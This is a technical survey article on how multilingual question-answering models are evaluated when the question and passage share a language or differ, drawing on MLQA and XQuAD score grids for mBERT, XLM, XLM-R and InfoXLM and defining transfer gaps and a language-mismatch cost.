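# Within-language and across-language evaluation of multilingual question answering

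## The three languages in a question-answering test, and the gaps between scores

Question answering is a standard test of how well a computer system can read. The system receives a question, usually with a passage of text, and must return the answer. Multilingual question answering extends the test to several languages, mostly without new training data. Collecting tens of thousands of questions with marked answers is expensive, and few languages other than English have such a collection. Researchers therefore take a language model whose initial training (pretraining) covered text in many languages, train it further on English questions and answers (fine-tuning), and test it in German, Hindi or Chinese. The score usually falls, and many researchers use the size of the fall to measure how well the model generalises across languages.

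The score can fall for several reasons, because the fine-tuning examples, the question and the passage can each be in a different language. Researchers use "cross-lingual" for a change in any of these three languages.

### Marking an answer in a passage

Most of the experiments use extractive question answering, in which the answer is always a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a short passage about precipitation. One sentence explains that droplets merge when they collide with rain drops or ice crystals "within a cloud". The question is "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", and the correct answer is "within a cloud". The model scores each position in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer and returns the best-scoring span.

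SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the usual English training set. It holds 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. About a fifth of the answers are dates or other numbers, a third are names, and most of the rest are ordinary phrases such as "property damage". Several later multilingual test sets keep SQuAD's format, so a model fine-tuned on SQuAD can be tested on them without changes.

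### Exact match and F1

The two standard scores both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a pair of human answers that makes a convenient example. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the prediction has two. Both predicted words occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover half of the reference, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

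$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The prediction scores 67 out of 100 on F1 and 0 on exact match. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the highest score, then averages over all questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human's answers against those of others, the results were 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the shortfall came from extra or missing words, as in the monsoon example, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling.

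Scoring needs some adjustment for other languages. For its seven-language test set, *MLQA* (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019) stripped punctuation in every script, removed articles in Spanish, German and Vietnamese as well as English, and used a separate method to split Chinese text, which has no spaces between words. The set also has only one reference answer per question, whereas SQuAD's test questions have at least three. When the paper rescored SQuAD with a single reference, the F1 of the English model BERT-Large fell from 91.0 to 84.8, even though its answers had not changed. Raw scores from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for measuring a gap.

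### Within-language and across-language tests

The grid below shows the possible tests for one model fine-tuned on English questions and passages, using three test languages.

| | English passage | German passage | Hindi passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English question** | within (training language) | across | across |
| **German question** | across | within | across |
| **Hindi question** | across | across | within |

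The diagonal cells are within-language tests, because the question and passage share a language. The other cells are across-language tests. The answer is always in the passage's language because it is a piece of the passage. A Hindi question about an English passage is a different test from an English question about a Hindi passage, and the two scores can differ. The number of across-language cells grows quickly as languages are added. XQuAD, a professionally translated portion of SQuAD that Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) released with *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, covers eleven languages including English, which gives 11 within-language cells and 110 across-language cells.

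The terms "within" and "across" come from Rajaee and Monz's *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (2024). Lewis and colleagues had already run both kinds of test under the names cross-lingual transfer and generalised cross-lingual transfer. In both studies, the German–German and Hindi–Hindi cells are examples of zero-shot transfer, meaning that the model was fine-tuned without task examples in German or Hindi, though it had been pretrained on plenty of ordinary text in both languages.

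Researchers also use the same terms more loosely, calling a test "within" if it is in the training language and "across" if it is in any other. That is the natural reading when there is no passage, as in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025), where GPT-4o-mini learned invented facts in English and then answered 97% of questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Under the loose usage, a Hindi question about a Hindi passage would count as "across" for an English-trained model. Below, it counts as "within", and "across" always means that the question and passage are in different languages. A comparison with the training language is called "transfer".

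### Two gaps

The transfer gap compares cells on the diagonal. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, define it as the score on the English test set minus the average score on the other languages. Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, write it as a formula. Let M_S be the model fine-tuned in language S, let E(M_S, T) be its score when question and passage are both in language T, and let L be the set of target languages:

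$$\text{transfer gap} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{T \in L}\left[E(M_S, S) - E(M_S, T)\right]$$

The within-across gap compares the diagonal with everything off it. Let E(M_S; q, p) be the score with the question in language q and the passage in language p. For N languages:

$$\text{within-across gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} E(M_S; q, q) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{q \neq p} E(M_S; q, p)$$

Suppose a model fine-tuned on English scores 80 in English, 70 in German and 60 in Hindi when the question and passage are in the same language, and averages 50 over the six combinations where the languages differ. Its transfer gap is 15, the English score minus the German and Hindi average of 65. Its within-across gap is 20, the same-language average of 70 minus the mixed-language average of 50. A second model with the same three same-language scores and a mixed-language average of 68 would also have a transfer gap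 of 15, but its within-across gap would be only 2.

Rajaee and Monz also report an across-language score for each language. The German score, for example, is the average over all pairs in which either the question or the passage, but not both, is in German, so it depends partly on how well the model handles the other ten languages.

Turc and colleagues point out that the transfer gap ignores how hard the task is in the target language. If even a model fine-tuned on Hindi questions did poorly on the Hindi test, a large gap would partly reflect the difficulty of the test. They propose dividing E(M_S, T) by E(M_T, T), which gives the share of the target-language model's score that the model fine-tuned on another language reaches. In Hu and colleagues' results on TyDiQA, a set with separately written questions in nine languages, multilingual BERT (one of the models described below) averaged 59.7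 F1 after English fine-tuning and 74.5 after fine-tuning in the target language, a ratio of about 0.8. A practical drawback is that the ratio requires training data and a separate fine-tuned model for every target language.

Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, measure something between the two gaps. They keep the question, the English reference answer and the prompt fixed and change only the language of the passage. On the grid, this is a move along the top row, from an English passage to a Hindi one. Over five models and 16 target languages, F1 dropped by 7.8 points out of 100 on the more demanding questions, about 17% of the English score. This design controls the content well, but the passage is now in a language the model may read less well and no longer matches the language of the question. We cannot separate the effects of these two changes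 on the score.

### Four multilingual encoders

Much of the evidence comes from four encoder models. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and cannot generate text. All four learn mainly by masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden tokens in a text from the remaining ones. The models differ in how much text they were trained on and, more importantly here, in whether pretraining included translated sentence pairs.

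Google released Multilingual BERT (mBERT) in 2018. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes its pretraining on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary and no mechanism that pushes translations towards similar encodings. The training data had no labelled translation pairs.

XLM comes in two versions, both introduced in Lample and Conneau (2019). *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* describes one version trained on separate texts in each language, much like mBERT. The other has an added objective that joins a sentence to its translation and hides words in both, so the model can use, for example, a French sentence to predict a hidden word in the English one. All the translated pairs involved English. You can't tell from the name XLM which version an experiment used. Lewis and colleagues tested the version trained with translated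 pairs, in 15 languages, while Hu and colleagues tested a 100-language model trained on Wikipedia with an objective similar to mBERT's.

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. They left out the translation objective used in XLM because they had found that XLM could score as well without it. Better tuning alone raised the score of XLM trained with the single-language objective from 71.3% to over 75% on a multilingual inference test, level with XLM trained with the translation objective.

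*InfoXLM* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2020) brought back translations by training the finished XLM-R further on about 42 gigabytes of translated text in 14 language pairs. It combined Lample and Conneau's objective with a new one, in which the model must pick out a sentence's translation from a large set of other sentences. Every pair again included English, so the training data never paired, for example, a Hindi sentence with its Chinese translation.

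XLM-R has a smaller transfer gap than mBERT. In exact match on XQuAD, Hu and colleagues measured a gap of 25.0 points for mBERT and 16.3 for the large version of XLM-R. On MLQA, the gaps were 27.5 and 19.1. Both models are old, and generative models have since replaced encoders in most uses. But six years after XLM-R's release, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) still described it in *mmBERT* as the state of the art among massively multilingual encoders. Their encoder, which, like XLM-R, uses no translated pairs, scored 77.6 on XQuAD, against 73.4 for the base version of XLM-R.

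### Why the drop is taken to measure generalisation

A parallel test set has the same questions and passages in every language, so a lower score in Hindi cannot come from Hindi readers having asked harder questions. Researchers can also compare a model's answers to the same question in different languages. On XQuAD, Hu and colleagues found that mBERT correctly answered about 60% of the questions in other languages that it had answered correctly in English, and about 20% of those it had got wrong in English. Translation can make a question easier or harder, however, so these comparisons hold only as far as the translated items are equivalent. Hu and colleagues also warn that scores are not directly comparable where the test sets differ between languages, as they do in MLQA and TyDiQA, which makes XQuAD better suited to comparing languages.

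The model is fine-tuned on thousands of English questions with marked answers and none in Hindi. Any skill it has at marking answers in Hindi must therefore come from this fine-tuning combined with what it learned from ordinary Hindi text in pretraining. On this reasoning, the Hindi score measures how much of the skill carried over, and the drop from the English score measures how much was lost. Turc and colleagues' objection applies here, since some of the drop would remain even after training in Hindi.

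Even if both premises hold, a small transfer gap does not show that the model has connected English to Hindi. Suppose that English fine-tuning taught the model only to look for the part of the passage that repeats the question's words. This method would work about as well on a Hindi question about a Hindi passage as it does in English. The transfer gap could then be close to zero, the value that Hu and colleagues describe as perfect cross-lingual transfer, even though the model had never related a Hindi word to an English one.

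Mixed pairs are meant to keep models from answering by matching words. In the precipitation example, the English question shares "droplets", "ice" and "crystals" with the passage. In the German question, those words become "Wassertropfen" and "Eiskristallen", which appear nowhere in the English text, so the model has to connect the words by meaning. Lewis and colleagues present mixed pairs as a useful test for this reason, given the evidence that question-answering models rely too heavily on word matching. Rajaee and Monz argue that the mixed setting measures cross-lingual ability more precisely and reliably, because the model must handle two languages at once and has fewer misleading cues. Mixed pairs greatly reduce word matching but don't eliminate it, since names and numerals often look the same in two languages, especially two that share an alphabet.

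The drop in score from same-language to mixed-language pairs is usually read as a measure of how far the model fails to connect the two languages, because the items are the same, the model has had no task examples outside English, and the shortcut through shared words is mostly gone. But fine-tuning on SQuAD never shows the model an input that changes language halfway through, so the drop could also come from the unfamiliar format, and the gap alone does not separate the two causes.

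### The further claim about shared representations

Many researchers also draw conclusions from a model's performance about how it encodes text. A shared representation is an internal encoding of a meaning that the model uses whichever language expresses it. If "ice crystals" and "Eiskristalle" have nearly the same encoding, we should expect good transfer, because fine-tuning in English adjusts something the model also uses for German. Pires and colleagues inferred from successful transfer in other language tasks, and from direct probes of the model, that mBERT forms multilingual representations. Numbers, web addresses and other word pieces that occur in every language have to share one place in the model's internal space, and Pires and colleagues suggested that these pieces may pull the words around them into a common region.

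*Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Hsu, Liu and Lee, 2019) bases an experiment on the idea that a model with language-neutral encodings should be able to handle text that switches between languages.

Artetxe and colleagues dispute part of this account. They took a model pretrained only on English, froze its inner layers and trained only new word embeddings for a second language. After English fine-tuning, their best variant scored within 1.1 points of a comparable model pretrained on both languages in a multilingual inference test. Transfer doesn't seem to require a shared vocabulary or joint pretraining, so transfer alone is weak evidence for the mechanism that Pires and colleagues proposed.

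Shared representation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that experiments can test. If a model encodes a meaning in the same way in every language, changing only the language of the question should lower its score only slightly, and it should be able to answer questions in one language about facts it learned in another.

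## MLQA: questions in one language, passages in another

To change only the language of a question, a researcher needs the same question in several languages and, for each language, a passage that contains the answer. MLQA has both in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Simplified Chinese. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research released it as a test set without training data. They argued that multilingual training data might be useful but multilingual test data was indispensable.

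### How the test set came together

To make a parallel test set, Lewis and colleagues looked for sentences that already existed in several Wikipedias. Translating everything, including the passages, would have been simpler, but translating documents at scale is expensive and can produce unnatural text. They used LASER, a toolkit that encodes sentences from many languages as comparable lists of numbers, to find sentence pairs with close encodings in articles on the same topic. They matched each language with English separately, then kept the English sentences that had matches in several languages.

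About 5.4 million English sentences had a German match and 1.1 million had both a German and a Spanish one, but only 1,340 had a match in all six other languages, and many of those were the opening sentences of articles. The team therefore required matches in only three other languages, which left 385,396 sentences. They sampled evenly from the possible combinations of languages so that any two languages would have many items in common.

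Crowdworkers then saw an English paragraph with the matched sentence in bold. They wrote a question and highlighted the shortest answer, which had to lie inside that sentence so that the question should be answerable in the other languages even where the rest of the paragraph is quite different. Each question received two further answers, and the average F1 between the three was 82, close to the 84 for SQuAD. The team discarded questions that workers found unanswerable, questions that largely repeated the matched sentence, and questions on which the answers barely agreed. Because the last filter could have removed hard questions along with bad ones, the team examined the questions it removed and found that only 8% were good but difficult.

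Professional translators translated each question and marked its answer in the target-language text, looking only at the matched sentence and its immediate neighbours. They also saw the English answer, which helped keep the amount of detail similar across languages. The target text did not contain the answer for 6.6% of the Vietnamese items and 21.9% of the German ones, and MLQA excludes these items.

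The finished set has 12,738 items in English and between 5,029 (German) and 6,006 (Vietnamese) in each other language. Of the English items, 9,019 exist in four languages, 2,930 in three and 789 in two. One item asks when the Angles migrated to Great Britain. The answer in English, German, Arabic and Vietnamese is the early Middle Ages, but the surrounding passages differ. The English passage mentions the Welsh word for the English language, while the Vietnamese one explains that the Vietnamese name for England came from Chinese.

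### XLT and G-XLT

Lewis and colleagues defined two tasks. In cross-lingual transfer (XLT), a model learns from questions, passages and answers in one language and is tested on questions and passages that are both in another. In generalised cross-lingual transfer (G-XLT), training is the same, but the test question is in one language and the passage, with its answer, is in a different one. Parallel items make G-XLT possible because a tester can replace a Hindi question with its Arabic version without changing its meaning.

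XLT is therefore the within-language test and G-XLT the across-language test. With seven languages, the first has 7 cells and the second 42.

A G-XLT score can reflect two language differences at once. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) call a difference between training and test language "transfer" and a difference between question and evidence language "interface crossing". An English-trained model that answers a Hindi question about an Arabic passage has to do both. Barati and colleagues add a third case, in which the evidence for one answer is spread over passages in different languages. MLQA cannot test this because each question comes with a single passage.

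### Same-language scores

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM (the version pretrained with translated sentence pairs) on SQuAD. They made all their tuning choices on English data and tested each model in all seven languages, alongside systems that used machine translation. The table gives F1 when the question and passage share a language. The two lower rows show later fine-tuned models. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) reprinted their scores from a 2023 benchmark.

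| Model | English | Spanish | German | Arabic | Hindi | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 77.7 | 64.3 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 43.8 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| XLM | 74.9 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| XLM-R Large | 83.5 | 74.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| TuLRv6-XXL | 86.6 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 78.1 |

XLM did worse than mBERT in English and better in the other six languages. Its transfer gap, the drop from its English score to its scores in the other languages, is 15.5 points, against 23.3 for mBERT. About 5 points of that difference come from XLM's higher scores outside English. Almost 3 come from its lower English score, which narrows the gap even though it is a worse result.

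XLM scored lowest in Hindi, 26.1 points below its English score. From that score alone, we can't tell whether the Hindi test was hard or XLM was bad at Hindi. Scores from later models largely resolve this. TuLRv6-XXL scored 82.2 in Hindi, only 4.4 points below its English score, so most of the shortfall was specific to XLM. These comparisons therefore always measure a language's difficulty for a particular model.

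### The full grid

The next table gives XLM's F1 for every combination of question and passage language, with the same-language scores in bold.

| Question ↓ / Passage → | English | Spanish | German | Arabic | Hindi | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **74.9** | 69.5 | 70.6 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| Spanish | 65.0 | **68.0** | 67.7 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
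| German | 58.5 | 61.7 | **62.2** | 54.9 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| Arabic | 50.8 | 54.0 | 57.4 | **54.8** | 44.4 | 48.7 | 40.9 |
| Hindi | 43.6 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 42.4 | **48.8** | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.7 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 48.9 | **61.4** | 46.5 |
| Chinese | 53.9 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 43.5 | 40.2 | 48.5 | **61.1** |

The seven same-language scores average 61.6 and the 42 mixed-language scores average 53.4, a drop of 8.2 points. For mBERT, the averages are 57.7 and 47.2, a drop of 10.5 points. Lewis and colleagues considered the 8.2-point drop relatively small, and inferred that multilingual models rely on word matching less crudely than researchers had feared.

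XLM scored higher on average when the question and passage were in the same language, but in 10 of the 42 mixed cells it beat the same-language score for that passage language. On German passages, for example, it scored 70.6 with English questions and only 62.2 with German ones. Four of the 10 cells are for Hindi passages, where XLM scored higher with questions in English, Spanish, German and Vietnamese than with questions in Hindi, though the margin for Vietnamese was only a tenth of a point.

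The comparison between English and German questions is cleaner than most in the grid because only the language of the question changes. Hugging Face's *MLQA (MultiLingual Question Answering)*, a dataset card, lists the number of test items in each cell. Every German item also exists in English, so both scores come from the same 4,517 items, with the same German passages and reference answers. Asking in English raises the score by 8.4 points, and by 10.8 points on the 4,918 Hindi items. The most likely explanation is that XLM handles questions better in English, the language it was fine-tuned in, and that this advantage outweighs any loss from mixing languages.

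Reversing the pair gives a very different result. The score for German questions about English passages was 58.5, which is 16.4 points lower than for English questions about English passages.

### The cost of mixing two languages

Depending on which cells we compare, then, mixing English and German appears to raise XLM's score by 8.4 points or lower it by 16.4. Both figures combine the cost of mixing with the difference between XLM's English and its German. The mismatch cost separates them. For languages 1 and 2, with E(q, p) as the score for a question in language q and a passage in language p, it is:

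$$C(1,2) = \frac{E(1,1) + E(2,2)}{2} - \frac{E(1,2) + E(2,1)}{2}$$

To see why this works, suppose that each score is the sum of a part that depends on the question language, a part that depends on the passage language, and a penalty for mixing:

$$E(q,p) = a_q + b_p - m_{qp}, \qquad m_{qq} = 0$$

Each of the four language parts, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, appears once in the same-language scores and once in the mixed scores, so they cancel, leaving the average of the two penalties, (m₁₂ + m₂₁)/2. Real scores won't follow this sum exactly, but it is a reasonable first approximation.

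For XLM on English and German, the same-language average is (74.9 + 62.2)/2 = 68.55 and the mixed-language average is (70.6 + 58.5)/2 = 64.55, a drop of 4.0 points. The figures below are this reference's calculations from the scores published by Lewis and colleagues, who did not compute this difference.

| Language pair | XLM | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–German | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| English–German | 4.0 | 5.1 |
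| English–Spanish | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| English–Arabic | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| English–Vietnamese | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| English–Hindi | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| English–Chinese | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| Hindi–Chinese | 17.2 | 12.4 |

Mixing Spanish and German between question and passage lowers XLM's score by almost nothing, even though its pretraining included no Spanish–German translations, only pairs that included English. The four largest drops among the 21 language pairs all involve Chinese. This is partly specific to XLM, since mBERT loses less than XLM when English is paired with Chinese and more when English is paired with Hindi.

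Sharing an alphabet seems to help. Among XLM's six pairs of languages in Latin script, the average loss is 5.0, against 9.6 for the other fifteen. This fits the point that names and numerals often stay the same between languages with the same script. But the loss is 10.2 between English and Vietnamese, which share an alphabet, and only 2.4 between German and Arabic, which don't. Barati and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a benchmark of 24 languages whose questions need evidence from two passages. The three systems they tested scored 12.0 to 23.7 F1 points lower when the evidence was in a different script, although the study did not compare the same items in both conditions.

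The mismatch cost also shows why averaging the gap language by language is misleading. Rajaee and Monz's across-language score for a language averages all the mixed cells that involve it. On XLM's grid, this score is 58.4 for English and 46.8 for Hindi, which is 16.5 points below the same-language score for English but only 2.0 below for Hindi. The average mismatch cost is about the same for both, at 8.8 for pairs with English and 9.5 for pairs with Hindi, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that XLM handles mixed pairs better when one of the languages is Hindi. English has a large gap because every mixed pair replaces XLM's best language with a worse one, while Hindi has a small gap because it is XLM's worst language and is always replaced with a better one.

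The 8.2-point average over the whole grid does not have this problem. Every language appears in the same number of pairs, so the differences in difficulty cancel, and 8.2 is exactly the mean drop due to language mismatch over the 21 language pairs. The problem returns when part of the grid is missing. If we kept the question in English and changed only the passage's language, as da Silva and Eicher did with other data, XLM's score would fall from 74.9 to an average of 62.1. A good part of that 12.8-point drop reflects how well XLM reads the other six languages.

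### Differences between the cells

All of this assumes that the cells differ only in language, which is not quite true of MLQA. The most serious problem is that the cells contain different items. According to Hugging Face, the test set has 11,590 items in the English–English cell, 4,517 in the German–German cell, 1,776 in each cell that mixes Spanish and German, and 1,430 in each that mixes German and Hindi. The mismatch cost for English and German therefore compares an English score over 11,590 items with three scores over a subset of them. If XLM's English score on that subset were 2 points higher than 74.9, the mismatch cost would be 5.0 instead of 4.0.

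Scores in cells with few items are also noisy. An average over 1,776 items has a standard error of up to about 1.2 points, so the 0.4-point difference for Spanish and German is indistinguishable from zero. The large drops, such as those for Chinese, are much larger than this error.

The passages are comparable across languages but not identical. Only the matched sentence should mean the same thing in every language, and the automatic matching sometimes paired sentences that differed in a name or a detail. The surrounding text varies in content and length. Passages are longest in Vietnamese and shortest in German, which may help explain why German passages do so well in the grid. The passages are also less independent than the method would lead one to expect. Lewis and colleagues found that volunteers had often translated the articles from English, occasionally starting from machine translation.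 That makes the passages more alike and probably makes the test a little easier than one built from independently written articles.

The non-English questions are translated from English, so poor translation could lower scores in some languages. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) shows that this risk is real in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Native speakers relabelled 200 items in each of three languages, and their labels matched the originals 90.5% of the time in English but only 66.5% in Hindi. The relabelling did not cover MLQA, where language experts reviewed 2% of the translated questions and the team replaced translators whose work fell short.

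Each item has a single reference answer, even though three people answered each question in English. The team kept the majority answer, which existed in 88% of cases, and otherwise the one that overlapped most with the other two. Using one reference means English is scored the same way as the other languages. It also lowers scores, as it did when the team rescored SQuAD. Because the same rule applies to every combination of languages, it should affect the level of the scores more than the differences between them.

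### Practice with mixed pairs

Some of the drop from within to across may come only from the unfamiliar format of mixed pairs. In *Promoting Generalized Cross-Lingual Question Answering in Few-Resource Scenarios via Self-Knowledge Distillation*, Carrino, Escolano and Fonollosa (2023) repeated the mBERT test on MLQA and obtained 59.4 within and 49.7 across, a gap of 9.7 points, close to the original 10.5. They then trained the model further on 1,190 translated questions from XQuAD. They took each question and its passage in four languages and paired every version of the question with every version of the passage, which produced 19,040 training examples.

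After this training, the within-language score rose by 1.8 points to 61.2 and the across-language score by 6.6 to 56.3. The gap between them fell to 4.9 points, about half its original size. A more elaborate method, which also trained the model towards its own earlier predictions, raised both scores further, but the gap was slightly larger, at 5.2.

A little over a thousand questions seem too few to teach a model how the vocabularies of seven languages correspond. mBERT had probably already learned much of this and needed practice in using it. Another measurement by Carrino and colleagues supports this explanation. Before the extra training, they looked at mBERT's ten highest-ranked answers to each question in MLQA's development set. For Hindi questions, 442 correct predictions ranked first and 504 ranked second to tenth, compared with 1,773 and 1,375 for English questions. With Hindi questions,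 the model often had the right span among its candidates but ranked another one higher.

Models may also learn to answer questions across languages from mixed-language text in pretraining. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained small generative models from scratch on equal amounts of English and one other language. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on the same kind of text after removing every document that contained both languages, about 2% of the total. On MLQA's mixed pairs of English with German or Spanish, exact match averaged 21.7 with the bilingual documents and 23.2 without them. Removing the documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on a standard 100-point scale.

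So a model can learn to match a question in one language with a passage in another without having seen both languages in the same document. But the models were weak and received five worked examples in each prompt. The scores also cover only pairs where the question and passage are in different languages, so they don't measure the gap between within-language and across-language performance.

### Wrong answers, and questions that are hard in English

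Lewis and colleagues read cases in every language where XLM's answer did not match the reference exactly. In 49% of them, the answer overlapped with the reference, and in 39% it was wrong. The remaining 12% were not model errors, since 7% were acceptable answers that shared no words with the reference and 5% were annotation mistakes. The proportions varied little between languages, so annotation problems do not explain why Hindi scores so much lower than English.

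XLM did better than average on "when" questions in all seven languages, and on answers that contained names. Dates often look similar across languages and have a recognisable form, which may be why they transfer well. "Where" questions were hard in Spanish, German, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Arabic or Vietnamese.

The team also tested whether the same questions were hard in every language. They split MLQA's questions by whether XLM's English answer shared any words with the reference, then scored both groups in the other languages. Scores were higher where the English answer shared at least one word, as expected, but XLM also answered a fair number of questions correctly in another language after failing them in English.

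Lewis and colleagues suggested that a language's grammar can make a question easier, and that some passages are shorter outside English. When they inspected these cases, the passages were often shorter, but not by enough to explain the result. Some of the result is probably chance, because a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a question is hard, and a model that narrowly missed a question in English could easily get it right in Spanish.

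This matters for the transfer gap, which treats the English score as the upper limit for the other languages. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, account for the difficulty of each question. They asked a model every question ten times in the source language, usually English, and ten times in each target language, and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a straight line to predict the success rate in the target languages from the rate in the source language. The slope is their measure of transfer, and a slope of 1 (reported as 100) means the model does equally well in both.

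The two measures can give conflicting results. On a multilingual multiple-choice test, the ordinary transfer gap widened from 2.7 points for a model with 1 billion parameters to 6.4 points for one with 27 billion in the same family, while the slope rose from 58.4 to 77.2. The larger model transferred more of what it could do in English, but its English score improved so much that the gap still grew.

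Bajpai and colleagues force their line through zero, which assumes that if a model never answers a question correctly in English, it will also fail in every other language. XLM's results on MLQA suggest that this assumption is too strict, at least when failure is judged from a single attempt. Ten attempts per question make it safer, and on Bajpai and colleagues' own benchmarks, lines without the constraint fit about as well and ranked the models in the same order.

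## XQuAD tested within and across eleven languages

XQuAD's 1,190 questions and 240 passages all exist in English and ten other languages, so each of the 121 combinations of question and passage language contains the same items. This makes its scores easier to compare across combinations than those of MLQA, where the questions differ from one combination to another.

### A fully translated test set

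Artetxe and colleagues randomly chose five paragraphs from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD's development set, which shares no articles with the training set. Gengo's professional translators translated the paragraphs and their questions into Spanish, German, Greek, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Chinese and Hindi. For each question, the team took the answer that SQuAD's annotators had given most often and placed marker symbols around it in the English paragraph. The translators kept the symbols around the corresponding words, and an online tool checked the format. XQuAD therefore has one reference answer per question, like MLQA.

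Gengo received the work in ten batches per language, so several people may have translated into the same language. Each article's text stayed in one batch to keep its wording consistent. Translators had to transliterate names as Wikipedia does. Others later added Romanian, and *XQuAD-ca* (2021) added Catalan as the thirteenth language, but the experiments below use the original eleven.

The drawback is that every non-English passage is a translation, which MLQA was designed to avoid. Artetxe and colleagues give an example of a faulty item about steam engines. The English question asks for another name, besides "firebox", for the space where an engine burns its fuel, and the answer is "combustion chamber". The Spanish question asks for a name besides "cámara de combustión", which is the marked answer. A model that understood the Spanish question would have to avoid the reference answer, while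 a model given the English question with the same Spanish passage could find it. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a translation mistake can lower a same-language score without affecting the score for a mixed-language pair.

### The 2024 results

Rajaee and Monz used English SQuAD to fine-tune three of the encoders described earlier: mBERT, the base version of XLM-R, and InfoXLM. They tested each model on every combination of question and passage language. The table gives F1 scores, each averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

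| Language | mBERT within | mBERT across | XLM-R within | XLM-R across | InfoXLM within | InfoXLM across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 57.0 | 84.2 | 58.1 | 85.1 | 73.8 |
| Spanish | 75.5 | 52.7 | 77.1 | 43.4 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| German | 72.7 | 50.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| Russian | 71.4 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Vietnamese | 69.2 | 46.3 | 74.3 | 33.9 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
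| Greek | 62.4 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 34.7 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| Arabic | 61.2 | 42.2 | 66.3 | 25.8 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| Chinese | 58.2 | 42.6 | 63.7 | 28.1 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| Hindi | 58.0 | 38.7 | 68.3 | 32.3 | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| Turkish | 55.1 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 31.3 | 69.9 | 61.4 |
| Thai | 40.0 | 26.1 | 66.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 60.1 |
| Mean | 64.4 | 44.2 | 72.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 64.5 |

A language's across score is the mean of the 20 cells in which only the question or only the passage is in that language. Averaging these scores over the eleven languages counts each of the 110 mixed-language cells twice, so the bottom row is the mean of all those cells. The gap between within and across scores is 20.2 points for mBERT, 35.2 for XLM-R and 9.3 for InfoXLM.

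XLM-R beat mBERT on same-language pairs in every language except English, where the two were almost level, but surprisingly did worse than mBERT on mixed pairs for nine of the eleven languages. XLM-R's transfer gap, the drop from English to the other same-language scores, is 13.4, close to InfoXLM's (12.4) and much smaller than mBERT's (22.1). However, its within-across gap is the largest of the three. Judged by same-language scores alone, XLM-R and InfoXLM would seem to generalise about equally well.

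Rajaee and Monz write that mBERT and XLM-R lose more than 50% on mixed pairs, but the paper's own tables give a mean F1 loss of 31% for mBERT and 49% for XLM-R. XLM-R does lose more than half in seven of the eleven languages, with the largest loss, 61%, in Arabic, but mBERT loses no more than 35% in any language. On exact match, mBERT's average falls from 49.5 to 30.9, a loss of 38%.

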